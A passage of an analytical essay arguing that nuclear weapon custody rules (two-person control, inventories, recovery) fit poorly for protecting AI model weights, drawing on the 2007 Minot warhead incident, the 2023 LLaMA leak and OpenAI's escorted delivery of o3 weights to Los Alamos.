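# Why nuclear custody analogies break down for digital model weights

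## Nuclear custody rules and the model weights they are compared with

Nuclear custody rules govern who may approach, move, maintain and arm a nuclear weapon, and under what conditions. In the United States they apply from the day a warhead leaves the factory until technicians take it apart. Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work, stored as a file that anyone with suitable hardware can run. Some AI developers and their advisers now believe a foreign state would go to great lengths to steal the weights of the most capable models. To protect them, they have borrowed nuclear practices, including coded locks, sealed facilities and a requirement that two people take part in each sensitive act. Whether these practices work for weights depends on the assumptions behind each nuclear rule about the object being guarded.

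### The four surety standards

The US military calls its combined program for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons "nuclear surety". *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear matters, describes the program's aim using the insiders' term "always/never rule". A weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it, and never otherwise.

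Four standards turn this into policy. The current wording comes from the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), issued as DoD Instruction 3150.02 on 17 December 2024. Positive measures, meaning the whole mix of procedures, safeguards and design features, must:

1. prevent weapons involved in accidents or incidents, or jettisoned from an aircraft, from producing a nuclear yield;
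2. prevent anyone from deliberately pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon, except on emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
3. prevent the same steps from happening inadvertently, in all normal and credible abnormal environments (a lightning strike or a burning aircraft is an abnormal one);
4. prevent anyone without authority from gaining access to a weapon or acting on it, "by physical or digital means", where this could lead to the weapon's loss or to any of the steps above.

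The department defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories and plants design and build the warheads, includes the same caution in its parallel standards in *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026). Both departments set numerical limits for accidents. The chance of a premature detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident. The fourth standard has no such limit. A failure rate would mean little for theft, since a thief adapts to the defenses.

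Much of surety deals with high explosive, stray electrical energy and fire, and has no counterpart in a data center. The fourth standard bears most directly on weights, and it also changed the most. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), it required only "adequate security of nuclear weapons" and referred to a separate security directive. The new text names the harms and the two ways someone might cause them. In the department's announcement, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the acquisition official Deborah Rosenblum said the standards had not substantively changed since 1960. The department changed them because new weapon systems rely increasingly on digital technology, which brings digital vulnerabilities.

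The revision is only partly complete. The Department of Defense's glossary defines "digital means" broadly, as methods of logical access to a weapon system's information technology, including its hardware, firmware and software. But it still defines unauthorized access as close physical proximity to a weapon, with an opportunity to tamper. Someone who reaches a weapon system over a network therefore violates the standard, but doesn't meet the glossary's definition of unauthorized access.

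The new standards also did not bind anyone on the day they were published, because changes to them take effect only after the department publishes implementing rules and the military services revise their own. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the department's new name, has entries as late as July 2026 but still shows the May 2021 version of the safety manual. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), a January policy directive, implements both the 2024 instruction and the 2014 manual.

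### The working rules

The standards set goals. The people who handle weapons follow more concrete rules, and these are what AI developers tend to borrow.

The best-known nuclear custody rule is the two-person rule. No one may be alone with a weapon, and each of the two people present must be able to recognize a wrong act by the other. The second requirement matters at least as much as the first, because a colleague who cannot tell correct maintenance from sabotage is little more than a witness. The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires every member of a two-person team to have a reliability certification, surety training and an assignment to the specific task, and to step in at once to stop an incorrect procedure. The team works inside a marked "no-lone zone". A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper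 with the weapon, even if nothing happened. A moment out of sight is a violation only if it gave that opportunity.

The Department of Energy has a category of secret information, Sigma 14, that covers ways to bypass a nuclear weapon's protections. The Department of Defense bars anyone with access to Sigma 14 from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. An AI company would find it hard to separate knowledge from access in this way, since the engineers who maintain the systems that run a model are often the people who best know where those systems are weak.

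The Department of Defense's two-person rule requires at least two people at every nuclear operation, while another rule limits the total to the number the operation needs. Each additional person could make a mistake or be recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

Reliability screening decides who may perform nuclear duties. Candidates go through a security investigation, a medical evaluation, reviews of their personnel file and qualifications, and an interview. Screening continues for as long as they hold the job. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a certifying official frequently observes their behavior and performance. Staff agree to let officials review their medical, mental health, police and employment records and credit reports. They are also subject to a drug-testing program and must report anything about themselves or their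 colleagues that may affect reliability. The official can suspend someone from nuclear duties without starting proceedings to remove them, for instance while they take a medication that might impair their performance. This is far more intrusive than a background check at hiring, and it depends on a military employer's powers over its staff.

Before any nuclear weapon operation, the responsible military department must certify the procedures, personnel, equipment, software, facilities and organizations involved. Any significant modification, which the Department of Defense defines as one that could degrade nuclear surety, requires a new certification before use with an operational weapon. Inspectors also examine each nuclear unit at least every 24 months unless it has a waiver. This approach suits equipment that stays the same for years. Under the same rules, a company that changes its model-serving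 software every day would have to either decide which changes count as significant or stop releasing changes.

All these measures are layered so that no single failure exposes a weapon. To prevent accidents, the Department of Energy requires one measure that interrupts each credible path to an unintended detonation, and a second, independent measure that interrupts it if the first fails. Independence is the hard part, because two locks that open with the same key amount to one lock. Against attackers, the Department of Defense lists five functions of a security system: deter, detect, delay, deny and defeat. Delay is useful only alongside the others. A fence does not stop a determined intruder, but it gives guards time to arrive.

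Use control measures permit authorized use of a weapon and prevent or delay unauthorized use, even if the guards fail. The best known is the permissive action link, a lock built into the weapon that blocks arming without the right code. Some weapons also have a command disablement system, which lets a person disable essential components without an explosion, and some have an active protection system, which damages or destroys those components automatically when it detects tampering. The Department of Energy wants its researchers to go further and make unauthorized use impossible unless the thief remanufactures the weapon.

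The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) requires measures for regaining control of a missing weapon. It calls this "recapture" while the weapon is still on a departmental site and "recovery" after it has left.

### What the rules assume about a weapon

Recovery makes sense only if there is one object to recover. The daily rules in the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for Long Term Storage and Maintenance Operations for Nuclear Weapons* (2024) are based on the same assumption.

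The U.S. Air Force keeps nuclear weapons in locked facilities, fully assembled except during maintenance, and requires a positive means of distinguishing them from dummies. When a weapon is transported, each courier hands custody to the next in exchange for a receipt. At any moment, a named person is responsible for a particular weapon in a particular place. Stealing the weapon removes it from that place, so the next count will reveal the theft.

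The weapon also spends nearly all its life idle, so the "never" half of the always/never rule applies every day, while the occasion for the "always" half may never arise. Units may not use the weapon to troubleshoot equipment, and they may train with it only where a specific rule allows. When it needs work, people do the work by hand at close range, so the definition of access could rest on proximity for a long time. Because such work is infrequent, the military can require a certified team, a written procedure and certified tools for each operation.

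Nuclear surety rules protect some information as well as objects, and this is where they come closest to the problem of securing weights. The Department of the Air Force keeps certain devices that have carried launch codes under two-person control until new codes replace the old ones. A code is as easy to copy as any other data, but its owner can make a stolen copy worthless by changing the codes. No one can make stolen weights worthless this way, because the file itself is valuable and still works after the developer has changed every password.

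### What weights are, and what a thief gets

A large AI model is a long chain of arithmetic whose behavior depends on numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers step by step to improve the model's outputs, and the weights are their final values. To run the model (called serving or inference), a computer loads the weights into the memory of accelerators, the chips, usually GPUs, that do the arithmetic. Each complete running copy is called a replica, and a popular model needs many at once.

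The file is small for what it contains. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up

10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte.

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. Training the model may have occupied tens of thousands of accelerators for months, but a thief who copies the weights doesn't have to repeat that work. Running the model still takes substantial hardware, though far less than training it did.

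The developer also loses most of its control over a model when the weights are stolen. When a customer uses a model over the internet, the developer can screen requests and answers, keep logs, limit the volume of use and close accounts. These controls run on the developer's machines, outside the weights. The weights do include the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds them can remove it with further training, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. The developer cannot patch the stolen copy, switch it off or find out how many more copies exist.

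The standard reference on preventing the theft of model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024 at RAND, an American policy research institute. According to a summary of the same name by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 attack vectors and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each. It uses this analysis to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, matched to increasingly capable attackers: amateurs, opportunistic professional criminals, crime syndicates and insiders, leading state agencies in their routine operations, and those agencies in their top-priority operations. Nuclear comparisons are most tempting at SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft named after RAND's top level, describes attackers with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of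 anything public.

### The wider dispute over the nuclear analogy

People compared AI with nuclear technology well before they argued about two-person rules for weights. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested that the most capable AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang went further in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They proposed a policy modeled on the Cold War, combining deterrence between rival states with non-proliferation toward everyone else. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected non-proliferation as a policy for AI. They argued that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that governments would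 do better to make society resilient to misuse than to try to confine the technology.

That dispute is about who will be able to build powerful AI. Custody is the narrower matter of how a developer keeps a file it already has. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) helps to separate the two by distinguishing algorithmic insights from weights. Algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge behind AI progress, are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some can leak in a brief conversation. Weights are a single digital artifact that, according to RAND, "can be centralized and secured". That claim is easier to accept for weights in storage than for weights in use, when a developer has to load them onto many machines at once. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that knowledge will spread, but a company would still have good reason to lock up its weights. Nor does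 believing that AI is as dangerous as the bomb guarantee that the bomb's custody rules will protect a file.

Taken out of their military setting, the nuclear rules come down to eight principles that a developer could try to apply to weights:

- **Accountable custody.** A named person answers for every item, and every transfer leaves a receipt. For weights, this would have to cover copies that software makes without anyone asking.
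- **Two-person control.** No one acts alone, and each person understands the task well enough to catch the other's error or sabotage.
- **Fewest people.** Access goes only to those the work requires, even when engineers need it often.
- **Continuous reliability screening.** Trust in a person is provisional, and someone keeps checking it.
- **Certification before use.** Nothing touches the protected item until an authority has approved it, and significant changes reopen the question.
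- **Independent layers.** A second barrier holds when the first fails, for reasons unconnected with the first.
- **Use control.** Possession alone does not let a thief use the item.
- **Recapture and recovery.** The owner can notice a loss, find what is missing and take it back.

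## The 2007 Minot warheads and the 2023 LLaMA leak

Recapture and recovery is the easiest of the eight principles to test, because there have been public custody failures for both nuclear warheads and model weights. In August 2007, the U.S. Air Force unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads more than 1,400 miles, and it returned all six to storage the night it discovered the mistake. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA language model on the internet, and nobody can recover the copies that spread from there.

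### Six warheads leave Minot

In 2007 the Air Force was moving its Advanced Cruise Missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana before eliminating them. Technicians at Minot replaced each missile's nuclear warhead with an inert payload. B-52 bombers then carried the missiles south, six under each wing on a rack called a pylon. A missile with a warhead looks the same from outside as one without, so someone has to shine a flashlight through a small diamond-shaped window and read a label to tell them apart. Bases could keep both kinds in one shelter, provided they marked the inert ones.

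The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a schedule change. Minot's munitions squadron replaced one of the two pylons due to fly on 30 August with another because the second pylon's missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. The squadron updated the movement plan but not the documents that crews used daily. In the Air Force's internal inquiry, *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, Major General Douglas Raaberg found that nobody followed the squadron's signed weekly schedule. Its shop chiefs worked from slides produced by a very junior airman. So technicians prepared the new pylon, while the handling crew had orders to fetch the old one, which still held its six warheads.

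The crew opened the shelter at 8:49 a.m. on 29 August. The rules required them to check every missile inside before starting any other work, and the Defense Science Board says this check should take about 45 minutes. Crews had got into the habit of hooking up the trailer during the check. This pylon left the shelter at 9:12, after 23 minutes, too soon for anyone to have properly checked the five pylons stored there. The tow driver was also required to verify the payload but did not. Nobody on the crew noticed that this pylon lacked the two paper signs that marked the flight's other pylon as ready.

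While the crew was at the shelters, the chief of the maintenance bay warned the handling section's assistant chief by phone that the pylon had never been through her shop. He promised to get back to her, but after checking with the crew's leader and another copy of the schedule, he decided the schedule was right and never called. Raaberg had no doubt that the bay chief would have stopped the move if the assistant chief had called her back.

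At 9:25 the munitions control center approved the tow. Its controller had access to a tracking database that listed the pylon as carrying warheads, but he didn't open it, and he testified that nobody had trained him to. The database still listed the warheads on that pylon when Raaberg wrote his report.

A loading crew, whose manuals did not require it to check for warheads, spent most of the day attaching the pylons to the bomber. A general conceded in *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the record of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on the incident, that the aircraft then stood on the flight line overnight without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require. In the morning, the B-52's radar navigator was required to inspect all twelve missiles but looked at only one, which was on the pylon with the inert payloads. The bomber took off at 8:40 a.m. and landed at Barksdale at 11:23.

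The B-52 sat at Barksdale Air Force Base for about nine hours. That evening a crew came to take the missiles into storage, and one airman noticed something unusual about them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How warheads made an unplanned flight*. A supervisor then did the flashlight check that people at Minot had skipped and found a live warhead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes*. The U.S. Air Force timeline puts the discovery between 8:37 and 8:50 p.m., which means the warheads had been out of their shelter for about 35 and a half hours. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the hearing, said "over 36 hours", and the Los Angeles Times' later time for the discovery gives a similar figure.

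Whether the Air Force ever lost custody depends on what the word means. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007), Newton insisted that the weapons had never left the custody of airmen. Levin asked at the hearing whether the pilots had known what they were carrying, and they had not. Airmen physically possessed the warheads throughout, but accountable custody requires a person who knows what he has. The young officer who kept the official account of the warheads told Raaberg that he alone was answerable for them, not the commanders above him.

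### How the Air Force restored the count

By 11 p.m. on 30 August, personnel at Barksdale had locked the pylon in a storage structure. The Air Force then verified every nuclear weapon in its possession and found no other discrepancy. Without this check, it would not have known whether the six warheads it had found were the only ones missing.

The reviews recommended checks to make another such mistake harder. Crews had once signed for bomber weapons by serial number at every handover. The Air Force had dropped this practice for bombers but kept it for the warheads of intercontinental missiles, which routinely leave the base. The Defense Science Board recommended restoring it for bombers. Raaberg suggested a radiation check on any missile leaving the storage area. Because warheads give off radiation, this check would not have depended on accurate paperwork or schedules.

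### A gap that nobody looked at

The Minot incident was not a success for physical custody. The shelter was six warheads short from 9:12 on the first morning, and a count would have revealed this, but nobody counted. Asked at the hearing how many people had failed in some duty, Raaberg agreed that about 25 was right. The error was discovered only when the crew at Barksdale found six warheads that should not have been there.

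Other physical losses have taken far longer to come to light. Admiral Donald's *Report of the Investigation into the Facts and Circumstances* (2008) examines a shipment of sensitive missile components to Taiwan in or around August 2006. The letter ordering the investigation is dated 25 March 2008, about nineteen months later.

Under physical custody, someone therefore has to check for a loss, but the evidence remains for as long as the item is missing. A count of the Minot shelter would have come up short at any time while the warheads were away.

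### Two models reach the public

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented it as a way for researchers without much computing infrastructure to study such models. Meta reviewed applications case by case and gave approved applicants the weights themselves.

A week later, on Friday 3 March, a link to the files appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop reported that the model spread quickly by torrent. People who download a file this way also pass pieces of it to others, so the supply grows with demand. Someone submitted a request to add the torrent link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. By 4 March, one user had the seven-billion-parameter version running in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to a post reproduced in gHacks' *Brace for impact*.

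Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) repeated Vice's judgment that no major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public before. Meta said it would continue its open research.

The leaker presumably had approved access or got the files from someone who did. If so, nobody broke in. Meta had given the weights to people it trusted, and it needed all of them to keep the files private.

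Mistral, a French AI company, had a similar leak in late January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on the social network X that the model was a quantized and watermarked version of an old Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access. Quantizing rounds each weight to fewer digits, which makes the file smaller but somewhat reduces the model's quality. A watermark is a hidden mark that can link a copy to its source.

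### What copying changes

The two kinds of loss differ on four questions.

| Question | Minot warheads | LLaMA weights |
|---|---|---|
| Does the owner still hold the object? | Minot did not. | Meta did, unchanged. |
| Does an inventory show the loss? | Yes, if someone takes one. | No. |
| Can the owner recover it? | Yes, and the Air Force did. | Only those copies it can find. |
| Can anyone prove the recovery complete? | Yes, with a full count. | No. |

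The first answer largely determines the others. Unlike removing a warhead, copying a file leaves the source unchanged, so an inspector who went through Meta's storage on 4 March 2023 would have found every LLaMA file in place and intact.

The Air Force knew how many warheads it owned, so it could confirm that none were missing by locating that many. Model weights can be copied, so their owner has no fixed total to check against. A thief who returns a drive may have kept a copy of the file, and so may anyone he sent it to. To confirm that the weights had been fully recovered, the owner would have to show that no other copy exists on any machine, and no search can establish that.

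In *Beyond the Binary*, a report on models whose developers deliberately publish the weights, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write that such models "come with no undo button". Anyone can copy and redistribute the weights indefinitely. The same is true after a leak, because leaked weights are the same kind of file.

Legal rights help less than they would with a stolen object. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Stanford researchers withheld the weights of Alpaca, their LLaMA variant, while they discussed the matter with Meta. The article points out the irony that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright while bad actors used the leaked model. Courts can also punish a leaker, which may deter the next one, but neither copyright nor punishment reduces the number of copies held by people who ignore the law.

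A watermark like Mistral's comes closer to a serial number. If a developer gives each customer a slightly different version of the weights, it can trace a leaked copy to the customer it came from, but only after getting hold of that copy. Both LLaMA and the Mistral model turned up in public because whoever leaked them wanted other people to have them. A foreign intelligence service would have no reason to post its copy on a message board, so the developer might never learn of the theft. Minot's warheads turned up at a base whose crew had instructions to look, whereas nobody is checking the places where stolen weights would end up.

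### Why a hash cannot count copies

Developers can use a cryptographic hash to check whether a file has changed, though people sometimes mistake this check for an inventory. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string, 64 characters in the common SHA-256 format. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same string. If a developer records the hash of its weights and later computes the same string again, neither accidental corruption nor sabotage has changed the file.

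The hash depends only on the contents of the file. For original weights *w*, a perfect copy *w′* and a hash function *H*,

*w′* = *w*, so *H*(*w′*) = *H*(*w*).

Any test run on the stored file alone, however sophisticated, gives the same result whether one copy exists or ten thousand, because stealing the weights by copying them leaves every bit of that file unchanged.

Thieves can use hashes too. Torrent software checks every piece it downloads against a list of hashes, so people who downloaded LLaMA from strangers could be confident that they had the same files the uploader had shared. Hashes are also a weak way to find stolen copies. Quantizing the weights, as in the Mistral leak, or training them a little further produces a file that works much the same but has an entirely different hash.

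Counting storage devices doesn't solve the problem either. Armed guards can escort a drive, as they did when OpenAI's o3 weights went to Los Alamos, but counting drives doesn't establish how many copies of the weights exist.

### Logs as a substitute for the missing object

A program has to read a file to copy it, and a computer can record who requested the file, when, how much of it they read and where the data went. For weights, an access log is therefore the closest equivalent to the empty space that a missing warhead leaves in a shelter.

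The log is more useful when someone reconciles it with other records. Software reads the whole file every time a new replica starts, so a busy developer's log will contain many full reads, nearly all legitimate, and a theft could look like one of them. If each read has to match a known replica, backup or test, an unmatched read is equivalent to a warhead missing from a count.

A log is still weaker evidence than a missing object, mainly because each read has to be recorded when it happens. The log also has to cover every route to the weights, including backups and the memory of machines running the model. An intruder with enough control of a system may be able to switch logging off or delete the entries. A missing entry looks the same as no activity, so it isn't visible in the way a missing warhead is.

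Logs also cover only the developer's own systems. A complete log at Meta might have shown only permitted downloads by approved researchers, because whatever happened next took place on computers that Meta did not run.

Someone also has to check the log. The Minot controller had a database that contained the right answer but never looked at it. Software can do this more reliably because it can compare every entry with a list of expected reads, though someone still has to act on the alarm. Limits on outbound data, such as Anthropic's, don't depend on counting, because they slow down any copy as it leaves.

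### The comparison with nuclear design secrets

A defender of the nuclear analogy could reply that warheads are the wrong comparison. Weapons laboratories also guard drawings, dimensions and test results, which a spy can copy without anything going missing.

This is a good reply, and the case of Klaus Fuchs supports it. Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. The laboratory still had all its documents. He confessed in January 1950, some months after the Soviet Union had tested a close copy of the bomb, and Soviet scientists still knew the design after his confession.

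The rules for design secrets therefore rely little on recovery. They are meant to limit how many people see the information, divide it into compartments such as Sigma 14, and treat a disclosure as permanent. A developer can adapt this approach to model weights much more easily than it can adapt the rules for warheads.

The comparison with model weights breaks down because a thief with a bomb design still has to build the bomb. The Soviet Union had a description of the bomb in 1945 but still needed about four years to test one. It had to build a reactor, produce plutonium, and find people who could turn the description into a working device. Guards can lock up plutonium and inspectors can weigh it, so a state that has lost its design secrets can still control the material.

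Weights are much closer to the finished product. The user who had LLaMA running on 4 March needed a suitable graphics card, the files and software to load them. He did not have to know why the seven billion numbers had the values they did, and Meta's own engineers could not have explained most of them. Simon Willison's *Introducing LLaMA* quotes the model's paper on the 13-billion-parameter version, which ran on a single GPU and beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks.

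The most capable models need more hardware than that. The one-terabyte file of a trillion-parameter model requires

10¹² bytes ÷ (80 × 10⁹ bytes per accelerator) = 12.5,

so at least 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the weights. Accelerators are in this sense the plutonium of the comparison, and controlling their sale does make stolen weights harder to use at scale. But 13 of them is a small purchase for the kind of state that SL5 has in mind, and many companies rent them out by the hour.

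Stolen weights probably lose their value sooner than a bomb design does. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that openly available models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. On those figures, a developer that keeps its weights secret for two years has protected most of the lead they gave it. But the stolen model stays as capable as it was, so if it can help someone build a weapon, it still can when better models are free.

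Weights are easier to guard than designs in one respect, because nobody can memorize a terabyte. A thief has to get a very large file out of the building, over a network or on a physical device, whereas Fuchs could carry the principles of the bomb in his head, where no search at the gate would find them.

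## The armed delivery of OpenAI's o3 weights to Los Alamos

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where scientists built the first atomic bombs. The representative brought locked metal briefcases containing storage devices with the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model (one that works through a problem step by step before answering). These details come from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, by Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026. The laboratory's own announcements confirm that o3 runs there but don't mention briefcases or guards.

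### Why the weights had to travel

Most customers use a model on the developer's own machines, according to *The classified frontier* (2026) from the technology newsletter Exponential View. A weapons laboratory cannot do this with classified material without sending secrets to a company's servers, so the model has to be moved to where the data is kept.

In January 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement to work with Microsoft to install o1 or another model from the same series on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos (*Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). Researchers at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the supercomputer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said the same day that it would move Venado to a secure, classified network.

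Vox dates that move to the secure network to August, three months after OpenAI delivered the weights, and reports that scientists first used the model for a wide range of research. In its announcement of 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said only that the move had come "earlier this year". *The classified frontier* gives the usual explanation for the briefcases, which is that OpenAI had to deliver the weights by hand because Venado is on a classified network with no outside connection. If August is right, Venado's classified status cannot explain the delivery by itself. Keating also describes the laboratory's computers as closed off from the internet, which may have been reason enough.

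### The copy and the journey

To deliver o3's weights, OpenAI had to copy them all from storage to the drives that went into the briefcases. Custody rules can determine who may make the copy, how many drives they fill and who holds each drive afterwards. But the original stays in storage, and any temporary copy stays on the machine that prepared the drives unless someone deletes it. OpenAI has not published who made the copy or whether a second person had to approve it.

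The weights most resembled a nuclear weapon while they were in transit. During the trip, this particular copy was a physical object in a known place, under guard. A stolen briefcase would have been obviously missing, and no remote attacker could reach a disconnected drive.

Guards help less against an insider who copies a drive and puts it back. A fast portable drive can read about a gigabyte per second. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but a one-terabyte file would take

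10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁹ bytes per second = 1,000 seconds,

or about 17 minutes. The briefcase would still arrive locked and complete. A tamper-evident seal would make this harder to hide. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Accountability Procedures* (2026), people counting warheads can rely on a sealed-container procedure instead of opening every container.

Encryption protects against copying more directly. Someone who copies an encrypted drive gets nothing usable if the key travels separately. The SL5 draft has a rule on moving weights by encrypted physical media, but neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has said whether the company encrypted these drives or how any key reached New Mexico. This is the most important gap in the public account, because anyone who copied the drives could have used the model if they were unencrypted or the key travelled with them.

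The escort also protected the laboratory. A drive from outside can carry malware into an isolated computer, which is probably how the Stuxnet worm reached Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. An unbroken chain of custody gives the recipient some reason to believe that nobody altered the drive on the way. A hash sent by a separate route would be a stronger check on the files.

### Loading and use

Loading the weights onto Venado left a copy on the drives, so the model existed in at least two places at Los Alamos until someone wiped or destroyed the drives. What happened to the drives is not public. Government rules generally treat a drive as classified once someone has connected it to a classified computer, which would have made it hard for OpenAI to take the drives home. According to Keating's dates, though, Venado was not yet on the classified network in May.

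The number of copies can rise again when the model runs. Los Alamos National Laboratory lists 2,560 Grace Hopper chips in Venado, each combining an ordinary processor with an Nvidia accelerator. If each replica of o3 needed 13 accelerators, like the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example,

2,560 ÷ 13 ≈ 196.9,

so Venado would have room for 196 replicas. It presumably runs far fewer, since it also has simulations to do. But software can start each replica without a courier or a receipt, and the machine has to decrypt the weights to use them.

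Researchers use o3 from their desktop computers, much as anyone else uses a chatbot. They receive text, so permission to use o3 does not give them the weights. Venado's administrators are the people in a position to copy the weights, and the laboratory has not published how many there are or whether they work in pairs.

Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high-performance computing, told Vox he was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on o3. Unlike a warhead, the model was installed for constant use by scientists at three institutions, one of them near San Francisco.

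OpenAI had less control over that work than it has over a model on its own servers. The January agreement provided for "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. These arrangements restrict use only while the laboratory follows them. Neither side has said whether the delivered copy has any technical control on its use, such as a license that expires. OpenAI also cannot remotely patch or withdraw a model on a closed network. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) refers to "advanced reasoning models" on Venado, in the plural, but doesn't describe how their weights got there.

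### How a warhead changes hands

In an equivalent warhead delivery, both the shipping and receiving bases update their records. When an Air Force base ships a warhead, the courier signs a receipt and the base's accounting section posts the shipment to its stock records. The receiving base inspects the weapon. If it can't do so on the day of arrival, it reports the receipt as interim and holds the courier's form until the inspection is complete.

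Twice a year, the officer responsible for the account and an independent verifying officer count the weapons by serial number. They record what they find on a worksheet that is blank except for the column headings, so they cannot tick off the entries they expect.

Suppose the sender has *N* items and the recipient has *M*. Moving one warhead changes the two totals like this:

(*N*, *M*) → (*N* − 1, *M* + 1).

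Delivering one copy of a model's weights, even if someone destroys the drives afterwards, changes them like this:

(*N*, *M*) → (*N*, *M* + 1).

Moving a warhead between bases doesn't change the total number of warheads, so if one is lost on the way, the records come up one short. Each delivery of model weights increases the total number of copies. OpenAI and Los Alamos could have had an accurate receipt for every briefcase and still been unable to tell from their records that someone had made an extra copy in transit.

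A receipt also transfers responsibility, which the U.S. Air Force divides into custody and accountability. Custody is control over a weapon's movement and over access to it, while accountability is the duty to keep accurate records. Different people can temporarily hold the two responsibilities. If a delay forces a base along the route to store a warhead, an officer there signs for custody but normally does not add the weapon to the base's own account. Someone else, whom everyone can identify, remains accountable for it.

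A receipt could make Los Alamos responsible for the copy it received, but OpenAI still had to protect the copies it kept. After the delivery, more organizations had to keep the same file secret. Microsoft also took part in the deployment, though it is unclear from the public statements whether its staff handled the weights.

Even the description of the item is less precise than it would be for a warhead. The laboratory's August announcement refers to "o3", while a nearly identical text from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the three laboratories, refers to "o-series" (NNSA, 2025). These are press releases, and the private custody documents may be exact. But "o3" is a product name, and a developer can produce several versions of a model under one name, whereas a hash would identify the specific file Los Alamos received.

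### What the escort achieved

Carrying o3's weights in briefcases improved security. Sending them over a network would have required a connection between OpenAI's systems and a weapons laboratory's supercomputer, which an attacker might have used in either direction.

OpenAI also knew who was receiving the weights. It delivered o3 to one institution that already guards nuclear secrets and can impose federal security rules on its staff, whereas Meta had approved many recipients for LLaMA.

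The closed system also limits who can query the model. This helps prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. *The classified frontier* recounts that Anthropic caught three Chinese developers generating more than 16 million conversations with its Claude models for this purpose. Nobody can distill the Los Alamos copy over the public internet. The user group may still be large, since Los Alamos alone has around 18,000 employees, but the number with access to o3 is not public.

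Moving Venado to the secure network cut off several scientific projects that had been using it. Partly for that reason, the laboratory planned two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less classified work. A company that applied the same restrictions to every machine that runs its models for customers would cut those customers off.

Much of the security at Los Alamos protects the laboratory's secrets. The closed network keeps outsiders from seeing questions about aging plutonium and the model's answers. If the laboratory trained its copy further on classified data, the new weights could contain some of those secrets, and strict custody would protect a file that existed nowhere else. Vox describes data from more than 1,000 American nuclear tests as training material for AI, but does not report that anyone has trained o3 on it.

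### The least protected copy

None of this made the original o3 weights harder to steal. OpenAI had released the model to the public the month before the delivery and was running it for customers in internet-connected data centers. A foreign intelligence service could try to steal the weights by getting into one of those data centers instead of robbing the armed convoy.

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used Los Alamos to explain what such a theft would mean. In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness*, he asked readers to imagine the Nazis obtaining "an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made in Los Alamos". The comparison works because it treats the bombs as if they could be copied like files, which real bombs cannot. Guarding one such bomb well would achieve little if an identical one were less well guarded.

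Simple probability shows how much the weaker fence matters. Let *p*₁ to *p*ₙ be the chance that someone steals each of *n* copies in a year, and assume that the thefts are independent. The chance of losing the model is

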